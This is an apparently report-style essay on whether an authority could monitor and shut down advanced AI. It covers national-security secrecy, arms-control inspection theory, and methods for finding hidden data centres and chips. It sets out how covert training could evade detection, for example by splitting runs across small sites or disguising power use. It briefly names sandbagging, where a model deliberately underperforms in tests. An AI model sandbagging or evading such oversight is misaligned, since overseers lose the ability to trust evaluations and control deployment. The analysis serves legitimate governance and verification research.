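The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs US military and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay". Agencies may build their own AI where no commercial product is suitable. They must test their systems and be able to monitor and correct them, but the memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for this and names no outside inspector. It leaves reporting requirements to a later policy and the most sensitive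 matters to a classified annex.

The memorandum also replaced the Biden administration's policy and related guidance. Under that policy, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) had listed prohibited uses of AI and required agencies to assess the risks of "high-impact" uses before deployment.

One clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The military would have good reason to want this, since a supplier could otherwise switch off a system during a battle. But the AI Kill Switch Act would send shutdown orders to companies, and a company might have no way to stop the military's copies, so the military might have to stop them itself.

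Civilian agencies disclose more. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) collects a yearly inventory of how they use AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) forbids agencies to leave a use off the public list just to avoid embarrassment. The 2025 inventory lists about 3,600 uses, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and other agencies leave out any AI that is part of a national security system. The Department of Defense's *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) cites the exemption but says the department remains committed to transparency.

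Even a complete inventory would not help a shutdown authority much. Agencies report what each AI use is for, who supplied it and, for high-impact uses, whether it has a fail-safe. OMB doesn't ask what the underlying model can do or where its copies run.

There is no public evidence that any government has secretly trained a model better than the companies' best. The memorandum directs agencies to close the "capability gap" between the AI available to the public and the AI available to national security staff, which suggests that in mid-2026 officials thought their own people were behind. But if an American or European military did train one in secret, these laws would not require it to tell an outside authority, because of the exemptions.

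### When the overseer is also a customer

The US government is also secretive about how it tests companies' models. The government's voluntary testing framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and does not clearly define "state of the art", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Next Web reports that officials have classified the hacking tests and the threshold at which a model is covered. This secrecy may reduce what officials see. People in the industry told Semafor that companies left out of the White House briefings might not volunteer for a review they know so little about.

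On September 1, 2026, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the reviews (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon released 132 pages, but they revealed very little (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

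On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which totalled 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The records include the seven-page framework and 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model before its release. The government refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

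Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to pass them, and the messages to AI companies drew on confidential customer lists. The case for withholding the framework is weaker. The government relied partly on an exemption for classified information, but The Next Web had reported in August that the framework was not classified. Officials may have classified it since, or it may contain classified passages. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

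The federal testing centre, CAISI, no longer publishes its assessments. It has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and has no permanent leader. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has also become less independent. Former officials say the White House has asked the centre's staff to report there informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan for three of its senior officials to work under the president's science and cyber advisers.

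Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both may be right. If the centre found a model too dangerous to use, it would be reporting this to a White House that had ordered the military to adopt the most advanced models quickly.

The United States faced a similar conflict over nuclear power, which the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated until Congress split it up in 1974. Congress gave civilian reactors to a new regulator but left nuclear weapons with the agency that built them. An AI authority could likewise end up supervising companies while the military supervises itself. Secrecy alone doesn't require this division, because inspectors can get security clearances, and the intelligence committees in Congress already see classified programmes.

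### Why states misstate their strength

A state dealing with rivals has stronger reasons for secrecy. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states ever go to war when both sides would do better to agree on the likely result without fighting.

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1, A would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would cost them *a* and *b* respectively. A prefers any share above *p* − *a* to war, and B would rather concede any share below *p* + *b* than fight. Because war is costly, both states always prefer some division of the territory to war.

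The two sides can fail to reach a deal if they disagree about *p*, A's chance of winning. Suppose each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whether or not it won. If A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, it will demand at least 0.6. If B thinks A's chance is only 40%, it will offer at most 0.5, so they may fight.

Two states that disagree about their relative strength could settle the matter by showing each other their forces, but each has reasons to mislead. A weak state can get better terms by seeming strong, and a strong state may hide an advantage so that its enemy doesn't prepare for it. In one of Fearon's examples, Japan could not prove its strength to Russia before their 1904 war without giving away its plans.

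AI that can find flaws in a rival's computer networks creates the same problem, because the rival would repair the flaws if the AI's owner demonstrated it. A state with poor AI might also keep quiet so that others would overestimate it. An authority therefore can't treat a state's silence as a confession, as it might treat a company's under the unraveling argument.

### How much can an inspector safely see?

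Inspections could in principle solve this problem, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections often fail because they reveal too much. Inspectors who visit a military base to look for banned weapons also learn how to attack the base.

Let *t* be the chance that inspectors catch a secret arms project in a given period. The inspecting state needs *t* to be high enough to deter cheating. The inspected state needs it to be low enough that the inspectors don't learn too much. Call these limits *t*min and *t*max. A deal that relies on inspections can exist only if

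*t*min ≤ *t*max.

The lower limit depends on what a cheat stands to gain. Let *G* be the gain from completing the weapon, *q* the chance of completing it in one period, *k* the cost of trying and *S* the benefit of the deal, which the cheat loses if inspectors catch it or if it completes the weapon and reveals it. Ignoring the small discount for future gains, cheating doesn't pay when

[*q* + *t*(1 − *q*)]*S* ≥ *qG* − *k*.

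With the invented values *G* = 30, *S* = 10, *k* = 1 and *q* = 20%, inspectors need at least a 38% chance of catching the project. If the project moves faster, so that *q* = 30%, they need a 71% chance. A state that could safely give inspectors only a 50% chance could make the first deal but not the second. Fast progress in AI would therefore make agreements harder to reach.

Inspections reveal too much when the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned, by attacking or by building up its own forces, than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. So the main obstacle to a deal is the other secrets kept near what inspectors want to see.

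Their theory fits the arms talks between the world wars. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so the great powers could limit them by treaty and rely on spies and newspapers to detect violations. They made no such deal on aircraft, because a factory could switch from civilian to military planes and only inspectors could have detected the change. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how few military supplies it had.

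A huge AI data centre is about as hard to hide as a shipyard, but its chips can do civilian or military work, and switching between the two takes much less time than refitting a factory.

### A data centre with civilian and military customers

Suppose several states agree to declare every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, and one of them has a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Businesses rent 90% of it and the armed forces use the other 10%.

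| What inspectors may do | What it shows about the agreement | What else it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Count chips and measure power use | The largest training run the site could manage | Where to attack, and how much computing power the military has |
| See which jobs ran on which chips | Whether a very large run took place | When the military is unusually busy |
| Read each job's code and data | What each job was for | Military plans and trade secrets |
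| Test the models | What the AI can do | How to defeat the military's AI |

With each step down the table, inspectors learn more about compliance but also see more secrets. Counting chips might be enough to enforce a limit on training. To learn what the AI could do, a shutdown authority would need to test the models, and the military would have the most reason to refuse that.

The state might offer to let inspectors see only its civilian chips. But a state that wanted to cheat would do the forbidden run on its military chips, and inspectors would miss it even if they saw everything else. If each chip carries out about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the military's 10,000 chips could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 290 days.

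The states could instead limit the closed part to 1,000 chips, which would take almost eight years to do the same training run. The inspected state could then keep its military work private with little room to cheat. The limit would fail if several closed sites shared the training. It would also do little to control the use of finished models, because 1,000 chips are plenty to run one.

Another option is to move the military's chips to a separate site. The civilian data centre would then be much safer to inspect, but outsiders would not see the military one at all. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar gap. According to Coe and Vaynman, inspectors closely monitored reactors and centrifuge plants, but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

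### What states have revealed in the past

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its germ weapons programme, partly behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect.

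Germ weapons are hard to inspect for some of the same reasons as AI. A laboratory can use much the same equipment to make vaccines or weapons. In the 1990s Russia let American and British experts into some civilian laboratories but kept its main military ones closed. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the treaty banning germ weapons, saying it could expose national security and commercial secrets.

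Iraq had joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq declared. At Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear centre, inspectors visited some buildings while scientists worked secretly on a bomb in others. The programme employed thousands of people, and the IAEA discovered its extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

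Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) focused its inspections on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Governments strengthened the system after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, and inspectors can now investigate suspicious sites more easily in states that have accepted the new rules. Baker knows of no major failure by the stronger system, although an undetected failure wouldn't be on record. An AI authority that received only a list of declared data centres would be in roughly the same position as the IAEA before 1991.

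The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. The five states it recognises as nuclear powers do not have to let inspectors into their arsenals. The United States and China might demand a similar exemption from an international AI body, which would need to see their systems more than any others.

South Africa is the most encouraging example of voluntary disclosure. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them. The government gave IAEA inspectors wide access, and they found no sign that it had kept any. But South Africa had not mentioned the bombs when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and it disclosed them after destroying them and many of the technical documents. By then inspectors could learn little that would help an enemy. The case is therefore weak evidence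 that a state would reveal an AI system it still relied on.

The United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect sites they still relied on. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed inspecting missile sites anywhere and at any time. The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually decided that the United States couldn't safely accept such inspections either. The two countries' 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed much narrower inspections. Coe and Vaynman explain that a sensor at one missile factory showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991.

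Under New START, a later treaty on long-range weapons that took effect in 2011, the inspected side could cover its warheads so that inspectors could count them but not study their design. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. They extended the treaty by five years in 2021, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts, but the inspections never resumed.

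Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. He complained that the West was helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases while asking to inspect them. His complaint may have been a pretext, but Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict the suspension, because the same inspection is more dangerous when an attack seems more likely. An AI agreement could break down in the same way during a crisis, when an authority would most need to see what was running.

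### Inspections that protect secrets

The factory sensor and the warhead covers worked because they revealed one fact and hid nearly everything else. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explores ways to do the same for AI. It deliberately assumes a hard case, in which developers can spread training across many small data centres, algorithms improve quickly, and treaties may have to cover even the secret work of armies and intelligence agencies.

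In one of their schemes, states would install special hardware in data centres to help verify what the chips were doing. They would also build a shared data centre, with equipment both sides had checked, that could analyse sensitive evidence and report only whether a state had kept the rules. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this would raise *t*max, because inspectors could detect more cheating without learning other secrets.

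| Type of agreement | Could states verify it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules on AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

This is a strong answer to the claim that military secrecy makes verification impossible, at least for data centres, but it meets the needs of a shutdown authority less well. The report was published in 2025, so five years would mean 2030, and leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic think AI could be doing most AI research by 2028. Both sides would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware or built a listening device into it.

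It is also easier to check that a state has kept a rule about computing than to find out what its models can do. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in a test, among the open problems in evaluating models. However, monitoring hardware in declared data centres would not reveal an undeclared one, so an authority would have to find it by other means.

Baker recommends starting with a limited inspection system. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, and states became used to inspections in lower-stakes settings first. An early inspection system for AI might cover only civilian data centres, as long as inspectors had the authority and methods to extend it later.

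### Would frightened leaders let inspectors in?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks the main obstacle is political. It has proposed an international agreement to halt work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). MIRI argues that leaders who shared even a fraction of its fear that such AI would kill everyone would accept quite invasive checks. For example, it suggests that the United States and China could place auditors inside AI companies, much as the US government keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants.

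The earlier formula partly supports this argument. Suppose a leader thinks a successful secret project would have a 5% chance of causing a disaster worth −100 and a 95% chance of bringing the gain of 30. The expected gain falls from 30 to 23.5. For the faster project, inspectors then need a 44% chance of catching it, instead of 71%. That is below the 50% that the state could safely allow, so a deal becomes possible. If the leader puts the chance of disaster at 23% or more, the project isn't worth attempting at all.

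MIRI wants leaders to believe that superintelligence would end humanity, but they would have to believe this about their own projects. A president could be terrified of a rival's AI and still trust the scientists at home to be careful. Soviet leaders knew how dangerous anthrax was, and they continued their germ weapons programme for years after it had killed their own citizens, although they did not think it would end humanity.

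MIRI also expects frightened leaders to threaten countries that refuse monitoring. It imagines a coalition telling them to accept it or risk the destruction of their AI infrastructure, and calls this "verification at gunpoint". The threat makes refusal worse for a state, but it also makes inspections more dangerous, because they show the coalition what to destroy. If that added danger lowered the safe limit from 50% to 40%, the deal in the example would fail again.

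By 1996, five years after the Gulf War, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and his security service's offices. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam feared for his life, since the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. MIRI could reply that the United States wanted Saddam gone anyway, while the coalition MIRI proposes would only want to control AI, but the inspected government would still have to believe that.

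Nuclear weapons are probably the best test of MIRI's claim, because American and Soviet leaders already believed that a nuclear war could destroy their countries. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 frightened them into serious negotiations, and within ten years they had agreed to ban most nuclear tests, limit the spread of nuclear weapons and cap some of their own missiles. But it took them until 1987, 25 years after the crisis, to agree to inspect each other's missile sites. They agreed only after American negotiators had designed narrower inspections and Soviet leaders had decided that their military was mostly protecting itself from embarrassment.

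MIRI concedes that the political will for its agreement doesn't exist today. It wants governments to act soon, because it expects verification to become harder once AI systems can do the research themselves.

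## Could an authority find AI that nobody had declared?

A shutdown authority could look for any AI that companies and governments kept secret. AI runs on chips that use a lot of electricity, give off a lot of heat, and need people to install and repair them. An authority that could follow these traces well enough could learn where AI was running without relying on anyone's honesty.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe two jobs for inspectors. The first is to check declared AI, by confirming that each model came from the training its developer described and that its test results are genuine. The second is to make sure that there is no undeclared AI, by accounting for all the work done in known data centres and then showing that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

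Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call layers.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log what they have done | Unsolved technical problems; some existing chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Hard to build, install and secure |
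| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices help estimate how much computing took place | Probably needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Depends on how well staff can lie |
| Intelligence agencies | States spy on one another | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

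Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, but engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. Taps and sensors have to sit beside the chips, so they cannot find an unknown data centre. To find one, an authority would probably depend on people who knew about it and on evidence such as satellite images, which Baker and colleagues treat as a less robust supplement.

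### Checking a known site

The owner of a data centre could declare that its chips only run finished models for customers, but secretly use some of them for training. During training, chips repeat a cycle of calculating and exchanging results, and their power use rises and falls with it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that a power meter outside the chips can detect this pattern among the declared work. Their test caught most long hidden training runs within a day. It withstood many attempts to disguise the training, although one kind of disguise made it less effective.

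Inspectors would also want to know how much hidden computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) treats this as an open question and derives an upper limit on how much hidden computing is possible for a given record of power use. If that limit were low enough, inspectors could rule out a large secret training run without reading any code. A state with military secrets on the same site would then have less reason to keep inspectors out.

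### Counting the world's chips

An authority could look for unknown sites by comparing the number of chips that manufacturers have sold with the number that inspectors have found. Epoch AI has the closest thing to a public census of chips, with sales estimated from manufacturers' revenue, company statements and analysts' reports.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's total of leading AI chips to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. The total is equivalent to 20.2 million H100s, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to an owner. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million had gone to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough limit on the size of the largest hidden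 cluster.

The limit holds only if the known owners are not hiding anything. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents. A company of that size could put 100,000 of them on an undeclared project by diverting 2% of its computing power. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the census also records chips by owner rather than by user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the chips they use.

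The total is uncertain too. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, and a 5% error in the world total would be a million H100-equivalents. The figures for China leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips reached China in 2024, despite American export controls.

Far fewer chips have a known location. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had placed only 15% of them in identified facilities, but that share is out of date. It comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 large American sites in November 2025, when the world's AI chips totalled about 15 million H100-equivalents. By September 2026 the database covered 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In early December, Epoch AI's *Methodology* put the database's coverage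 at 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

Epoch AI, a private research group, roughly tripled its coverage in about a year, using mostly public sources. A government that could demand sales records and customs documents would presumably find more. But Epoch AI was mostly looking for sites whose owners had announced them, applied for permits or attracted press coverage, and the owner of a secret site would try to avoid all three.

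### What satellite images show

Epoch AI usually starts with a tip. After The New York Times reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land and matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They estimate how much power a site can use from the number and size of its cooling units, then use that figure to estimate how many chips it holds. Six sources gave power estimates between 139 and 190 megawatts (MW) for each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas.

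Smaller sites are harder to recognise, because their cooling equipment looks like everyone else's. The table uses figures that Koopmanschap and Barten collected.

| H100-equivalents | Power use | Cooling equipment | Data centres at least this large, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large units, unusual for a building of this size | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Like a hospital's or a hotel's | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
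| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary commercial air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The evidence is thin because, as they acknowledge, it comes from a single analysis. In that analysis, a program written by Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below that size. They add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But satellites could also miss some sites above 10 MW. Epoch AI points out that Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

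The 10 MW figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think concealing 100,000 would be difficult. A state can use satellites without asking the country below for permission, which is a great advantage over the other methods.

### Searching electricity records

An organisation could also split a training run among many sites, each too small for a satellite to pick out. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results so often that engineers put them all in one place. Newer methods let each site work alone and exchange updates with the others only occasionally.

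In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) asks whether an American authority could find such sites from electricity data. The smallest site in the study has 16 H100 chips. Each chip and its share of the server use about 1 kilowatt (kW), and cooling adds about 60%, so the site draws roughly 26 kW. An average American household uses about 1.2 kW, so a 16-chip site in a home would be very conspicuous.

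Businesses are harder to search. Parshall studied them using a federal survey of commercial buildings, real meter readings and a national model of building energy use. About 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings use more than 25 kW on average. But most businesses use far more power at some hours than at others, while AI training runs day and night. Of 796 larger buildings with meter readings, only six had a load as steady as a training site's. An AI site with its own meter would therefore stand out, and inspectors could rule out the few other buildings with similar loads by visiting them.

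Utilities already search for hidden loads. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who used more than 3.8 kW on average, a seventh of what a 16-chip site would need. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that they did this at about 4,000 sites, each using 20 to 40 kW. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power it sent down each line with the power its customers' meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

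BC Hydro could find the cannabis growers because they stole electricity, which left a gap between the two measurements. The same comparison would not reveal an AI project that paid its bills. Parshall accepts that electricity data would not directly identify such a project if it was inside a business that used far more power than the project. The data could still produce a list of places where the project might be, which inspectors would then have to visit.

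### How many places would inspectors have to visit?

Suppose there are *N* possible locations, *h* of them contain hidden AI, and inspectors visit *n* at random. The chance that they miss every hidden site is about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*h*. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, they need

*n* = *N*(1 − 0.05^(1/*h*)).

With 10 hidden sites among 10,000 candidates, this comes to about 2,600 inspections.

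| Hidden sites among 10,000 | Aim | Inspections for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Find at least one | 2,600 |
| 1 | Find it | 9,500 |
| 10 | Find all of them | 9,950 |

A project spread over many sites is easier to discover, because finding any one of them can reveal it. One hidden site may be enough for a treaty inspector to prove a violation, but a shutdown authority has to stop every copy. If there were ten sites, it would have to inspect nearly every candidate to find them all by random visits. It might avoid this by questioning the staff at the first site and following the network connections, but the people running the other nine would have reason to move as soon as they heard about the first.

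The inspectors also have to recognise a hidden site when they visit it. If they miss it half the time, they would need about 5,200 inspections instead of 2,600. If there were only one hidden site, visiting each of the 10,000 candidates once would give them only a 50% chance of finding it.

Parshall applies the same reasoning to the United States, where about 235,000 sites could each hide 16 chips. The study gives inspectors two years because, under a strict treaty, any training run that lasted longer would fall behind one started later with better hardware and methods.

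| Size of the secret training run | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,600 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 270 |

In Parshall's worst case, where small sites can hide inside much larger businesses, the numbers rise to about 40,000, 6,700 and 800. OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so a large country could manage most of this.

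The hardest case in the table, 10²⁵ FLOP, is also the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Smaller runs are even harder to find. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only two 16-chip sites, and by Parshall's method inspectors would have to make about 91,000 visits a year for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

An authority might settle for less than a 95% chance of discovery. By the same calculation as for a company's fine, a 50% chance is enough to deter a rational cheat if the penalty is as large as the gain. For the run of 10²⁵ FLOP, that would take about 6,100 inspections a year instead of 24,000. A 50% chance is less likely to deter a government or company that believes advanced AI would bring it enormous power, because there may be no available penalty nearly as large as that gain.

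Parshall excludes sites that generate their own electricity off the grid and assumes that the authority can trust the electricity data. That assumption is reasonable when the American government is looking for a private project in the United States, but a government running its own secret project could supply false records. Parshall describes the result as one for the domestic case, not as a method for the United States to find hidden chips in China or for China to find them in the United States.

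### Informants

A good tip can replace thousands of inspections. If an informant narrows 10,000 candidate sites to 100, inspectors have a 95% chance of finding a single hidden site by visiting 95 of them.

More people know about a large project, so someone is more likely to report it. Suppose each person who knows about a project has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is about 92% if 500 people know and about 10% if 20 do. Splitting a project into small sites may hide it from satellites but expose it to more people. Parshall estimates that 130 sites would need at least one or two people working only on repairs, and adds that electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice something unusual.

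The 0.5% is the weak point in this calculation. Tens of thousands of people worked on the Soviet germ weapons programme, yet its size stayed secret for years. People in such a programme may believe in it, fear for their families or not know what the whole project is for. A company in a country with a free press would find it much harder to keep that many people quiet.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) still expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, partly because they can reveal facts that no meter records, such as what a project is trying to build. Both also need little new technology, so an authority could start them while engineers were still working on the chips.

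### Following chips from the factory

An authority would have much less searching to do if it knew where every chip went after manufacture. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of hoping to detect secret data centres, because very few companies can make advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Because Huawei's production in China is growing, tracking would also need Chinese cooperation.

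Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to a registered data centre, count them there and install cameras to check they stayed. Future chips might also report their location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay in each answer would show the farthest the chip could be from that server. This would work only if nobody could extract the secret key that identifies the chip, since another device could then answer in its place.

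MIRI's proposed halt to superintelligence relies heavily on such tracking. Under the draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a coalition led by the United States and China would do three things about chips:

- locate the existing ones, using sales records, intelligence, power data, inspections and whistleblowers
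- track new ones from the factory
- monitor what the registered ones are doing

The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using today's models. Owners would not have to register groups of chips smaller than Parshall's 16-chip site.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking new chips and monitoring registered ones to remain feasible even if the authority has to control much smaller amounts of computing power. In the worst case, the authority could halt production or cut the electricity to a registered site. They expect the search for chips that are already hidden to fail first. But if no new chips could reach hidden sites, the authority would only have to find those hidden before the agreement began, and these would gradually wear out. Each year that states allow untracked sales therefore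 adds to the number of chips the authority might have to find.

A member of MIRI's technical governance team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape the system, but says that nobody knows. AI 2040, a scenario in which governments agree to a pause, assumes a secret project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. It predicts that such a project would make slow progress, because without a pause about half of the 200 million would be doing AI research, 200 times as many as the secret project has.

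The comparison matters if the worry is that a cheat might overtake everyone else, but the absolute amount matters more to a shutdown authority. A hidden stock of 10,000 chips, the same number as the military's share of the data centre in the earlier example, would again need about 290 days for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but 500,000 could do it in six. Even the 10,000 would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. MIRI set that limit cautiously, and developers had already trained models above it by 2025, so breaking it would not necessarily produce anything new. Still, a cheat could break the agreement's main rule even if the system worked as well as its designers hope.

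### What the chips cannot tell an authority

Finding a hidden data centre does not show what its AI can do. The same chips could run a customer service chatbot or a team of hacking agents. A model's size is also a poor guide to what it can do, as OpenAI's Internal Model 1 showed. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors may prove that a model stayed below a compute limit or test score set by the rules, but somebody still has to work out whether a model that meets those conditions is safe.

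To learn more, the authority would have to get the model from the site and test it, and such tests have limits. The owner might also have erased or moved the model before inspectors arrived.

Better algorithms are even harder to detect, because researchers can often develop them with few chips. MIRI cites early research in which about two thirds of recent AI innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. A laboratory could therefore do much of this work on equipment it would not have to register under the proposed agreement. The benefits of some innovations appear only in large training runs, which inspectors would be more likely to notice. MIRI suggests that anyone training above 10²² FLOP on monitored chips should submit their code so that inspectors could check it for unapproved methods.

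Scher and colleagues would also ban some research directly and enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and similar means. MIRI argues that the people who matter most to frontier research may number only in the hundreds, so auditors could watch them fairly closely. It concedes that it does not yet have a workable definition of the banned research.

Running a trained model also takes little hardware. A site below the agreement's registration limit could have up to 1,280 gigabytes of memory on its AI chips, enough to hold the weights of the top open-weight models, which take up about 1,000 gigabytes. An authority could find every large data centre and still miss a copy of such a model on 16 chips at an ordinary business.

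## What happens to oversight as human-level AI spreads?

An authority has its best chance of seeing every powerful AI system while only a few organisations can build one. That period may be short. Rival developers often match a leading model within months, and some of them release their models for anyone to download. The authority then has to find and watch each new organisation that has such a system, and as training methods improve, each one needs less hardware.

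### How a capability spreads

A developer spreads a capability most directly by publishing a model's weights, because anyone can then copy, run and change the model. Developers have built more than 170,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Many of these are probably small or nearly identical, so there are fewer separate dangers than models, but an authority still could not examine them all.

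Developers can lose control of their model weights through leaks or theft. In 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but about a week later somebody posted the weights on a public forum. That leak was public because the person responsible wanted others to use the model. A spy agency that stole a model would keep quiet, and the developer might never notice because it would still have its own copy.

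A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without the file, by asking it many questions and training a new model on the answers. Researchers call this distillation. The developer may not notice, because the questions can look much like any customer's. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the original's abilities and took 3% of the computing power to train. DistilBERT was tiny by today's standards, so the saving in computing power may differ for a leading model.

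Other developers reach human-level AI through their own research. Their job is easier than the leader's was, because they know the goal is possible and can read published papers or hire people who have worked on similar models. Cheaper training helps all of them and lets organisations with less money and fewer chips try.

### How long do the leaders stay ahead?

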